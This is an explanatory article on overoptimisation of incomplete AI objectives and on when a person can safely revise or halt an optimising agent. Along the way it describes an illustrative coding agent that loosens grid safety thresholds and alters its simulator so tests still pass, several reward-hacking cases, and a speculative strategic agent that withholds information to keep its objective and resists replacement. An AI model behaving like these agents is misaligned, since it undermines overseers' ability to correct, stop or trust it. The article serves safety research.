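# Revising or Halting an AI Agent's Objective While It Optimises

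## Why a fixed, incomplete objective fails

An AI agent optimises by changing the world to raise the value of an objective, which a person has to supply. People cannot write down everything they care about, because some of it is hard to measure, some is hard to put into code, and some occurs to nobody until it has gone wrong. The agent therefore works on a proxy objective that covers only part of the person's true utility. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the agent keeps gaining on the proxy objective while true utility falls. Someone watching may be able to replace the objective or switch the agent off while it is optimising, but the case for doing either depends on what happens when nobody intervenes.

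Economists study a similar problem in contracts. No contract covers every circumstance, because drafting takes effort, people make mistakes and some terms are impossible to enforce. The party doing the work can therefore honour every written term and still leave the other party worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies this idea to AI agents, using a model simple enough to allow proofs.

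### The attribute model

In this model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, each giving the level of one attribute (a measurable aspect of the world that the person cares about). Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. The person's true utility U is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.

The feasible states s are those that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, which stops the person from having more of everything. C also rises strictly with every attribute, so the constraint works like a budget. Each improvement uses up some of a shared resource, and once the resource has run out, one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

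The person picks J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives the agent a proxy objective that depends only on those J and strictly increases with each of them. The objective leaves the other attributes unmentioned. The agent then moves continuously from the starting state through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it optimises completely, meaning that in the long run the proxy objective approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. They otherwise treat the agent as a black box and assume nothing about its route. The unmentioned attributes hold resources that the agent can use elsewhere, so it can have reason to reduce them without any ill will.

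The example is a content recommender, software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees next. Its designer, the person in this example, cares about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (roughly, whether users have meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and the interface's space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy objective.

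### Where the agent ends up

By Theorem 1, if the agent's path converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If one were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy objective, which does not depend on it. This would reduce C and leave room to raise one of the named attributes a little. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the original state could not have been final. This argument holds however much the person values the attribute being lowered.

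This does not yet prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum may still be optimal, depending on how bad the minimum is.

The recommender example shows both sides of this. The starting state and route below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the platform begins with a chronological feed that does poorly on the two measured attributes and well on the other two, at (1, 1, 7, 7) in the order given above. The squares sum to 100, and U is 16. The proxy objective is the sum of the first two attributes, and the agent raises those two equally while lowering the other two equally.

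At first this benefits the designer. True utility U reaches 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the highest value the constraint allows. But the proxy objective is only 10 there and can go higher, so the agent continues. At (7, 7, 1, 1), U is back down to 16. When diversity and well-being reach zero, ad revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and U is 14.1, below where it began. Between those last two points, the proxy objective rises only from 14 to 14.14, while U falls by nearly 1.9.

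If the lower bounds on diversity and well-being are 5 instead of 0, the same agent with the same proxy objective settles at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state.

### Sensitivity

The rate of exchange changes along that route. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it. For the recommender this is 1/(2s_i), so the more plentiful an attribute is, the less utility each further unit of resource spent on it adds.

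At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so each small unit of resource the agent shifts towards the named attributes gains seven times what it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and a further shift gains nothing. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity is about 0.07 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.5 for diversity and well-being, so the agent loses seven units of value for each one it adds. Its objective doesn't count this loss because it omits diversity and well-being.

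### When the loss has no limit

A drop from 16 to 14.1 is modest. The paper's stronger claim is that, under certain conditions, a fixed and incomplete proxy objective eventually leaves the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount.

Stating it takes one definition. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimisation is u-costly if true utility ends up at u or lower on every path that takes the proxy objective to its highest attainable value. (If the proxy objective only keeps returning towards that value and never settles, the requirement is that true utility keeps dropping to u or lower.)

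Theorem 2 concerns the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u to the person (C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u), ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. This set is closed, so it is compact if it is also bounded, meaning that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the state stays feasible and worth at least u. If the set is compact for every u, then for every u, every incomplete proxy objective and every unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold B such that optimisation is u-costly if that attribute's lower bound is below B. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee of harm fails for at least some proxy objective.

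Compactness leads to harm as follows. For a fixed u, the set of acceptable states is compact, so the proxy objective reaches a maximum at some state in the set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state and spending the freed resource on a named one gives a feasible state that scores higher than any acceptable state, provided the lower bound leaves room for the step. An agent that drives the proxy objective towards its limit must eventually exceed the best acceptable score, and from then on U is below u.

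The converse is proved by construction. If the collection is not compact for some u, there is a sequence of states, each worth at least u, along which some attribute increases or decreases without limit. If it increases, the proxy objective can consist of that attribute alone. An agent that visits those states in order then pushes the proxy objective to infinity, while true utility returns to at least u at each state. If the attribute decreases, a proxy objective on all the other attributes gives the same result, though the proof takes more work. A minimal example has two attributes, with U = s_1 + s_2 and the constraint s_1 + s_2 ≤ 0. Starting from (0, 0), the agent can raise the first attribute forever while lowering the second by the same amount, and the person never loses any utility.

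The theorem requires both compactness and a low enough lower bound on an attribute the objective doesn't mention. The supplementary material, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), singled out compactness as the key criterion, but the paper lists both, and the second matters just as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example that meets these conditions, but it does so only loosely. Its acceptable states form a compact set, but resource use is a sum of squares, which rises again below zero, so pushing well-being into negative figures would use up resource instead of freeing it. The agent therefore stops lowering well-being at zero, wherever the lower bound lies, and the loss stops growing.

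A different constraint removes that stop. In this example, which is again an illustration and not from the paper, U is still the sum of four attributes, but the sum of e^(s_i) must be at most 4. The agent starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), where U is 0 and the constraint holds with equality. Its proxy objective is the sum of the first two attributes. However far the agent lowers the other two, e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) stays below 4, so the proxy objective stays below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The unmentioned attributes still go all the way to their lower bound. True utility ends at about −18.6 if that bound is −10, and at about −198.6 if it is −100. The further loss of 180 raises the proxy objective by only 0.000045.

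One bottomless attribute is enough. Let diversity stop at 0 and well-being at −100, and U still ends near −99.

How much the person gains by naming more attributes also depends on which of the two constraints applies. The table shows true utility at the end of optimisation when the proxy objective is the sum of the named attributes.

| Attributes named | Squares sum to at most 100 (start: 16) | Exponentials sum to at most 4, lower bound −10 (start: 0) |
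|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 10.0 | −28.6 |
| 2 of 4 | 14.1 | −18.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 17.3 | −9.1 |
| 4 of 4 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

With the squares, a designer who names three attributes ends up better off than at the start. With the exponentials, omitting even one attribute still leads to a loss, which grows as the bound drops. A nearly complete objective can be good enough when the damage is limited, but Theorem 2 covers the case where it is unlimited.

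Compactness is awkward to check directly, and Proposition 1 offers an easier test. It has three parts, which together suffice:

- each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute;
- ∂C/∂s_i stays above some fixed positive number for every attribute.

The first part of the test requires diminishing returns per unit of resource. In the proof, the state keeps moving in an arbitrary fixed direction. If no attribute falls, the state soon becomes infeasible. If some fall while others rise, then far enough out the rising ones have lower sensitivity than the falling ones, so each unit of resource moved from the falling attributes to the rising ones reduces utility. The third part ensures that the amount moved keeps growing with distance, so the total loss eventually exceeds any limit. The test is sufficient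 but not necessary. The exponential example fails the third part because e^(s_i) shrinks towards zero as s_i falls, yet its acceptable states still form a compact set. No attribute can exceed ln 4, so the others cannot offset a very low one enough to keep U from falling below u.

Both theorems describe the end of the process but don't specify when it comes. In the recommender example, true utility rises for a good while before it starts to fall, whereas in the exponential example it falls from the first step because the starting state is already the best one. An early rise in utility is therefore no evidence about whether Theorem 2 applies.

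### How far the result depends on this model

Theorem 2 is unusually strong in that it covers every incomplete proxy objective and every method of optimising it. It can be this general because it considers only proxies that omit some attributes altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth, who found the result insightful but argued that simplified proxies which respond to every attribute also deserve study. The paper gives a condition under which such a proxy can also be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives true utility to its lowest level. In a simpler version of the set-up, with finitely many states, one wrong value is enough. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. The agent's values match the person's on three settings, but the agent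 ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, highest. These results show only that some proxy meeting the condition is catastrophic, whereas Theorem 2 holds for every proxy that omits attributes.

An objective can also fail by including an extra reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a three-state example where the agent must pass through a slightly unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, because people value it as a step towards the goal, an agent that optimises the proxy may stay there forever and get the lowest possible average true reward.

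In other models, the harm depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus an error and examine the goal among the candidates that score highest. If goal and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, harder selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to its level without selection. Unlimited harm requires a further condition, which their construction meets by giving the error its thickest tail exactly where the goal is worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Normal errors remain benign as long as the goal varies more than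 the error does, while in one heavy-tailed case optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The method of optimising also matters. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score avoids the severe failures that can occur when the model is trained on the same kind of score with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In all these accounts, a large loss requires states that are terrible for the person and still score well. The resource constraint in the attribute model guarantees that such states exist, whereas in the error models they exist only if the tails have the right shape. Nobody knows in general what shape the tails have for a real objective.

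The agent's competence matters too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They prove that a safe reward function would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the person wants. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and a second theorem only partly relaxes it. Under their conditions, a random or simple policy is safe because serious damage takes skill. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for keeping outages low. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

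They also prove that a suitably limited agent can improve on the starting point even with a poor proxy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Likewise, a recommender too weak to go beyond (5, 5, 5, 5) would have served its designer perfectly. But limiting the agent also limits what it can deliver, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the objective as a possible way to avoid that loss. They leave open whether such updating can avert catastrophe, and under what conditions.

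## How the revision scheme works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalise continual updating by adding regular reviews to the attribute model. At each review, the person can replace the agent's objective or switch the agent off. In their view, whenever people and AI agents interact, the person does something that conveys information and the agent's objective changes as a result. They therefore model only the change of objective, not how the person brings it about.

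### The protocol

The review interval is a fixed number δ > 0, so review T takes place at time Tδ. Each review starts a cycle of three steps.

1. The person sees the whole trajectory so far, that is, the state s^(t) at every time t from 0 to Tδ. The person then sends the agent either a proxy objective Ũ^(T) or the off signal.
2. The agent produces a rate function f^(T), which gives the rate at which each attribute will change from then on. After the off signal, f^(T) is zero. After a proxy objective, f^(T) must describe a path through feasible states along which that objective increases (if it can) and tends to the highest value that any feasible state allows. If the person sends the same objective as last time, the agent keeps the same rate function.
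3. The agent follows f^(T) until the next review. For t between Tδ and (T+1)δ, the state is s^(t) = s^(Tδ) + ∫ f^(T)(u) du, with the integral running from Tδ to t.

The paper's definition numbers the reviews from 1, but its proofs start at time 0, when the person picks the first objective and can see only the starting state.

The first term in step 3, s^(Tδ), means that the state carries over, so a new objective takes effect from whatever state the agent had reached under the old one. In step 2, the agent plans a path for all future time, as if its current objective will last forever, although it may follow only the first stretch, of length δ, before the person intervenes.

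The content recommender can illustrate all three of the person's options, again with invented numbers. As before, the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) for ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, respectively. Between reviews, the agent raises each named attribute by 2 and lowers the others equally to stay within the constraint.

| Review | State | True utility | The person sends |
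|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 | ad revenue + engagement quality |
| 1 | (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 18.8 | the same objective |
| 2 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 | the same objective |
| 3 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16.0 | diversity + well-being |
| 4 | (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 18.8 | the same objective |
| 5 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 | off |

At review 2 the person lets the agent continue when they should have stopped it, and it overshoots. The new objective at review 3 doesn't restore the original feed, so the agent has to work back from (7, 7, 1, 1), which takes two more intervals.

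A fixed objective is the special case in which the person sends the same Ũ at every review. The last rule in step 2 then keeps the rate function the same, so the stretches join into one path, s^(t) = s^(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du, as in the original model. The rule is needed because the agent is a black box. Without it, an agent that received the same objective again could choose a new route at every review, each beginning with a tiny improvement, and never get near the maximum.

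The protocol still differs slightly from the original model. It requires the proxy objective to keep rising where it can, while the original model only requires it to approach its highest value in the long run. Theorem 2 covers both kinds of path. Under the theorem's conditions, a person who attends every review but never changes anything ends up as badly off as one who never attends.

### What the protocol takes for granted

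At each review, the person in this model sees the exact level of all L attributes, including those the objective omits. They also know their true utility function U well enough to calculate sensitivities, because the proxy objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend are U with the unmentioned attributes held at their current levels. The person's only limitation is that one objective can name at most J^max attributes, which is fewer than L.

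This combination is odd, since someone who knows U could presumably just give it to the agent. The paper answers that engineering and cognitive constraints make it intractable to list every attribute for the agent. That is plausible when the list is very long. It fits the recommender less well, because the designer leaves out well-being as too hard to measure, yet would see its exact level at every review under the protocol. These assumptions are compatible if the designer can judge well-being occasionally, say by interviewing users, but can't measure it easily and often enough for software to optimise it. The paper doesn't make this argument. It leaves uncertainty about preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work.

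The agent adopts the new rate function as soon as the person sends a message, and it never misunderstands the message. Step 2 doesn't depend on what the person might send next, so the agent doesn't plan for later revisions and has no reason to hide information or protect its current objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution requires an agent that doesn't hinder the person's ability to adjust the objective, and they cite the off-switch game, a model of an agent that can disable its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell writes more bluntly in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that the analysis "presumed the ability to stop the system and arbitrarily modify its incentives".

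In this model, halting the agent causes no loss. Only the agent changes the state, so every attribute stays at its last level after the off signal. A real platform that switched off its recommender would leave users without a feed, and its ad revenue would not stay at 5. Reviews also cause no loss in the model, however frequent they are.

The model also assumes that no damage is irreversible. The constraint C depends only on current levels, not on how the world reached them, so in the table the agent rebuilds diversity and well-being by retracing the path along which it reduced them. On a real platform, some users who left in the meantime would not come back.

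### How it differs from similar designs

Treating all interaction as a change of objective simplifies the mathematics, but it hides differences between this scheme and other ways of controlling an agent.

A person who can only stop the agent must accept one of the states it reaches while pursuing the original objective. Suppose the recommender's objective names only ad revenue, and the agent at first raises it by lowering diversity and well-being equally, leaving engagement quality at 1. The highest true utility that stopping can achieve is then about 18.2, when the three changing attributes all equal 5.74. A person who can also revise the objective could make engagement quality the next one. If the agent raises engagement quality by lowering the other three attributes equally, true utility reaches 20 when all four equal 5.

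The revision scheme lets a person correct an agent's objective after it has acted, whereas a veto blocks single actions in advance. In one of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a coffee-making robot has an objective that ranks drinks. To save money for better brewing equipment, it starts buying beans from black-market producers who damage the environment. A person with a veto would see the purchase in advance and could refuse it, but the objective would stay the same, so the robot would still have a reason to look for another supplier of the same kind. Under the revision scheme, the purchase goes through and the person discovers its effects at the next review. The person can then add the state of the environment to the objective, which gives the robot a reason to avoid all such suppliers.

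Other agents infer the objective from what the person does. In another version of the coffee example, the person picks a drink from a menu each morning, and the robot learns their preferences and corrects what look like slips. Because it does not know about the person's weekly calorie budget, it takes the occasional low-calorie choice for a mistake and ends up making only high-calorie drinks. The agent in the revision scheme takes each objective literally, without inferring what the person really wants, and ignores earlier objectives except to check whether the new one is the same as the last. Hadfield-Menell also describes a hybrid, where the person writes a series of objectives for different environments and the agent treats the whole series as evidence about the person's true utility. In his experiments with human participants, this reduced the effort of designing objectives and improved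 the agent's performance in new environments.

Retraining after a failed run is different again, because the failure does not affect the next run. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an agent that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The agent found that it could score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Designers can respond to such a failure by rewriting the reward and starting a new race, having lost only some computing time. The recommender's designer at review 3 cannot start over in this way. The difference depends on whether the world resets, whatever happens to the software. A company that trains a new ranking model from scratch and installs it on the same platform is still revising, because the new model inherits the users and content that the old one left behind.

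### Where the idea comes from

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the theory of incomplete contracts behind the model to Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990). A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this ideal, and even one that looks complete usually isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but they haven't written that down.

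Parties to a contract also leave some gaps on purpose. In planned renegotiation, they write an incomplete contract because they know too little at the start, and they expect to revise it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see planned, repeated revision of an AI agent's reward as the direct counterpart. They also describe contracts that the parties expect a third party, such as a court, to complete.

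Norms outside the contract fill many of the remaining gaps before anyone goes to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot is rewarded for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human mover paid per box would walk around the vase. The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the mover expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed after breaking one, and so acts as if the contract had a clause about breakages.

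When a contract with a human mover leaves something out, courts and customs supply the implied terms, such as not breaking a vase. Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that keeping an AI agent in line with changing norms requires constant iteration over its objectives. In the revision scheme, the person supplies the missing terms at each review. But the mover avoids the vase on the first trip, whereas the agent may have broken several by the time the person adds vases to the objective.

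Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't expect iteration to be enough. They conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can read a community's norms and predict what it would condemn. Language models have some of this ability. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that they absorb many signals about norms from their training data, though a model might still recommend an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. An agent built on a language model probably knows that people dislike broken vases, but the agent in the protocol would ignore that knowledge because it responds only to its current objective.

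The comparison with contracts suggests where to look for remedies but doesn't show that they work. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contribution as mostly a conceptual framework. The comparison also fails in several places.

Parties to a contract postpone decisions because they expect to learn something, whereas the person in the protocol knows U from the beginning. The person revises the objective because it has room for only a few attributes, and when the state changes, different ones belong in it. Hadfield-Menell similarly argues that planned renegotiation is an imperfect analogy for the hybrid scheme, because a complete objective that works in every environment does exist. He thinks a better analogy is a person who doesn't yet know which kind of coffee they like and can only find out by trying several.

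Human agents also have goals of their own and a limited amount of effort to give, so an employer can choose how strong to make an incentive. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a weaker incentive is sometimes better. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. The attribute model has no equivalent remedy, because its agent optimises completely whatever the size of the reward. Dividing the proxy objective by ten wouldn't change what the agent does.

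The sharpest difference is that the protocol lets the person replace the agent's objective without getting its consent or compensating it. An employer who wants to change a contract usually has to pay the agent to give up the old one, and its terms determine how much the agent can demand. An AI agent has no goal until its designer provides one, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as the agent's stated reward differs from what the person wants. In a part of their analysis that they call speculative, they suggest that people may have to "buy out" a sufficiently strategic agent before it accepts a new reward, and that such an agent might withhold information to keep the old one. They also draw on a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to have one's choice carried out, and real authority, the ability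 to get it carried out in practice. The protocol gives the person both by definition.

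## What the power to halt guarantees on its own

The off signal is the simplest of the person's powers, and the one left if revision fails. To determine what it guarantees, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell judge each plan the person could follow by the lowest true utility that any agent allowed by their model could cause, and look for the plan with the highest such minimum. Proposition 3 states that the best guaranteed gain over the starting state is zero, and that the person obtains it by halting the agent at once.

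### The worst-case agent

Halting at time 0 leaves the world as it was, so the gain is zero for any agent. The proof must then show that every other plan can end in a loss.

Suppose the person instead sends a proxy objective that leaves at least one attribute unmentioned. The agent raises one named attribute at a rate of ε and lowers one unmentioned attribute at a rate of 1/ε, where ε is a small positive number. The proxy objective rises, and lowering the unmentioned attribute frees more than enough resource to raise the named one. By the first review, at time δ, the named attribute has gained εδ and the unmentioned one has lost δ/ε. A smaller ε shrinks the gain and enlarges the loss, so for a small enough ε, true utility is lower than at the start. The person can halt the agent at that review, but halting doesn't restore what the agent has destroyed. Revising the objective doesn't help either,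 because the agent can do the same with the next one.

In the recommender example, let the review interval be one unit of time and ε be 0.2. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent raises ad revenue to 1.2 and cuts diversity to 2. True utility falls from 16 to 11.2. The squares now sum to about 55 out of a permitted 100, so the agent has left almost half of the shared resource unused while gaining 0.2 on its objective. Lower bounds on the attributes limit how much the agent can destroy, but the conclusion still holds as long as some attribute missing from the objective starts above its bound.

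A person can also get a gain of zero by never switching the agent on, so against this agent the power to halt guarantees nothing more than leaving it off would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsatisfying and unsurprising, and they go on to assume an efficient agent, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so serves the proxy objective. The proof also unrealistically requires an agent that can change the world at unlimited speed, because 1/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks.

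### What a speed limit adds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a speed limit only to show when revision guarantees improvement. The same limit also bounds the loss when the person can only halt the agent, which follows from a short derivation that is not in their paper.

Suppose true utility changes by at most G per unit of distance the state moves, and the agent's speed is at most v. True utility can then fall by at most G·v·t in a time t. The person reviews the agent at intervals of δ and halts it at the first review that shows a loss. The off signal takes effect after a reaction time τ. If the last good review was at time Tδ, the next one shows the loss at (T+1)δ, and the agent stops at (T+1)δ + τ. The final state is therefore at most G·v·(δ + τ) worse than the state at the last good review.

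The protection that the power to halt provides depends on what the person counts as a loss. If they compare each review with the previous one, true utility has not fallen at any review up to the last good one, so the final state's utility is within G·v·(δ + τ) of the best they have seen. If they compare each review with the starting state, they protect only the starting level, but the agent may pass through a temporary dip in utility without being switched off.

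In the recommender example, true utility falls fastest when all four attributes fall equally. Each then drops by half a unit per unit of distance, so G = 2. With hourly reviews and no delay, the loss is at most 0.2 when v is 0.1 an hour, and at most 20 when v is 10. If every attribute has a lower bound of zero, true utility always lies between 0 and 20, so a limit of 20 guarantees nothing. Both limits are slightly higher than necessary, because an agent whose objective is the sum of two attributes can't let that sum fall. It does the most damage by lowering the other two equally, which reduces G to √2 and the limits to about 0.14 and 14.

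More frequent reviews help only up to a point, because the reaction-time term, G·v·τ, remains even if the person watches continuously. At a speed of 10 an hour, a reaction time of ten minutes allows a loss of 3.3. To keep the loss to 0.2 at that speed, the review interval and reaction time must total no more than 36 seconds.

Proposition 3 still holds under the speed limit. A slow agent can lower an unmentioned attribute while barely raising a named one, so a person who will accept no loss must still halt it at once. The limit also applies to each run separately. If the person restarts the agent after each halt, the losses from ten runs at the lower speed could total 2.

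### Choosing a stopping point from the proxy alone

A person can halt at the first loss only if they can see true utility. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping point that depends only on the proxy and on how wrong it might be. They studied training, which adjusts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. Stopping training early means accepting a policy that is less than optimal for the proxy.

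They first measured how often stopping would help. Their test problems were small: grids, a walk along a cliff edge, branching trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. In each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in steps to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, true reward peaked and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They call this a Goodhart drop, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The size of the drop grew with the distance between proxy and true reward, but was not significantly related to the number of states. Because the rewards were drawn at random, the 19.3% does not estimate how often objectives that people write would fail.

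Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a convex solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Training moves the policy roughly along the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may point away from the true reward. Each further face bends the path again and makes a drop in true reward more likely. In the recommender example, the constraint acts like these faces, since the agent can raise ad revenue and engagement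 quality only by sliding along the edge of what is feasible.

When a step gains a lot of proxy reward for the distance it covers, it points nearly in the proxy's own direction, so any reward close to the proxy also gains. Let θ be the largest angle the person thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (counting only the part that can affect how policies rank), the next step lowers some reward within that angle of the proxy. The stopping rule is to halt just before that step. If the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, as it does under steepest ascent, this stopping point gives the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

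The recommender example shows how much the rule's results depend on θ. This calculation is not from the paper, but the paper's geometry applies because true utility and the proxy objective are both plain sums. The angle between them is 45 degrees. As the agent moves from (1, 1, 7, 7) towards (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the rule produces these results.

| Assumed largest angle (θ) | State where the rule stops | True utility |
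|---|---|---|
| 0° | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 30° | (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54) | 19.3 |
| 45° | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |
| 60° | (3.54, 3.54, 6.12, 6.12) | 19.3 |
| 75° | (1.83, 1.83, 6.83, 6.83) | 17.3 |
| 85° | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 |

With the correct angle, the rule stops at the best possible state without the person looking at diversity or well-being. This is partly luck, because of all the rewards 45 degrees from the proxy, true utility here is the one that would fall first. A person who trusts the proxy too much lets the agent run past the best state, while too little trust means never starting the agent.

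The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, where Karwowski and colleagues had drawn both rewards and could compute the angle. But it also lost true reward, on average about 10% in the random problems, 20% in the trees, 30% in the grids and 44% on the cliff, and in some runs it lost all the true reward. Most runs had no drop to prevent, so any reward they lost brought no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

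They also limit how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the shortfall is at most D − d·cos θ, where D is the greatest distance across the solid and d is the distance from the first policy to the stopping point. D is the most that training could gain, and d·cos θ is what the proof assumes it has gained already. That assumption is exact while the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, but the true gain can be smaller once the path has bent along a face, so the bound is more reliable for runs that stop early.

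The guarantee depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the person assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from occasional expensive checks such as expert judgement. They also sketch a procedure for requesting a better proxy whenever the rule would halt optimisation. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the error bound shrinks to zero, but they did not test it.

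### Stopping by watching the true objective

Since 2025, most work on stopping has relied on some measurement of the true objective instead of an assumed error bound. How well this works depends partly on how true reward changes as optimisation continues. If it rises to one peak and then falls, a person can safely stop at the first decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-n, the method of keeping the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. A larger n optimises the proxy harder. They conclude that, as n grows, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

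Their theorem covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers on the proxy has a true reward of 19u − 36u² + 20u³, which is bounded and never negative. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is then 2.50 with one answer, 2.67 with two, 2.62 with five and 2.94 with a hundred. It falls and then rises again, so a person who stops at the first decline misses the later gain. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

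Even if true reward changes direction only once, it may fall before it rises. Stopping at the first loss would then end the run during the decline, before the rise. The attribute model allows such dips because the agent can take any route that raises its objective.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that calculates the best stopping point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In a synthetic test, the proxy and the true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of answers by proxy score. Once n reached about 50, choosing less greedily, with a setting tuned by HedgeTune, raised expected true reward by 10% over always taking the top answer. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best choice was not to optimise at all, which is the advice of Proposition 3 in a much milder setting.

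*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems. When a model began to exploit flaws in its reward depended on the training recipe, chance and the model's initial inclination to do so. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made the exploitation worse. A person who halts at a fixed time, learned from an earlier run, would therefore often stop too soon or too late.

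The person also has to watch the right thing. In an experiment from *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a model learned to answer biomedical questions while GPT-4o-mini checked its answers. The checker's reward levelled off around step 50. The model's answers became much shorter around step 60, it began to avoid searching for evidence around step 110, and its language drifted around step 140. A review at step 100 that looked only at search and language would have found nothing wrong. As in the recommender example, most of the damage came after the proxy had nearly stopped improving, so a plateau in the proxy can be a reason to look more closely. A weaker checking signal caused none of these failures, but it also led to a lower reward.

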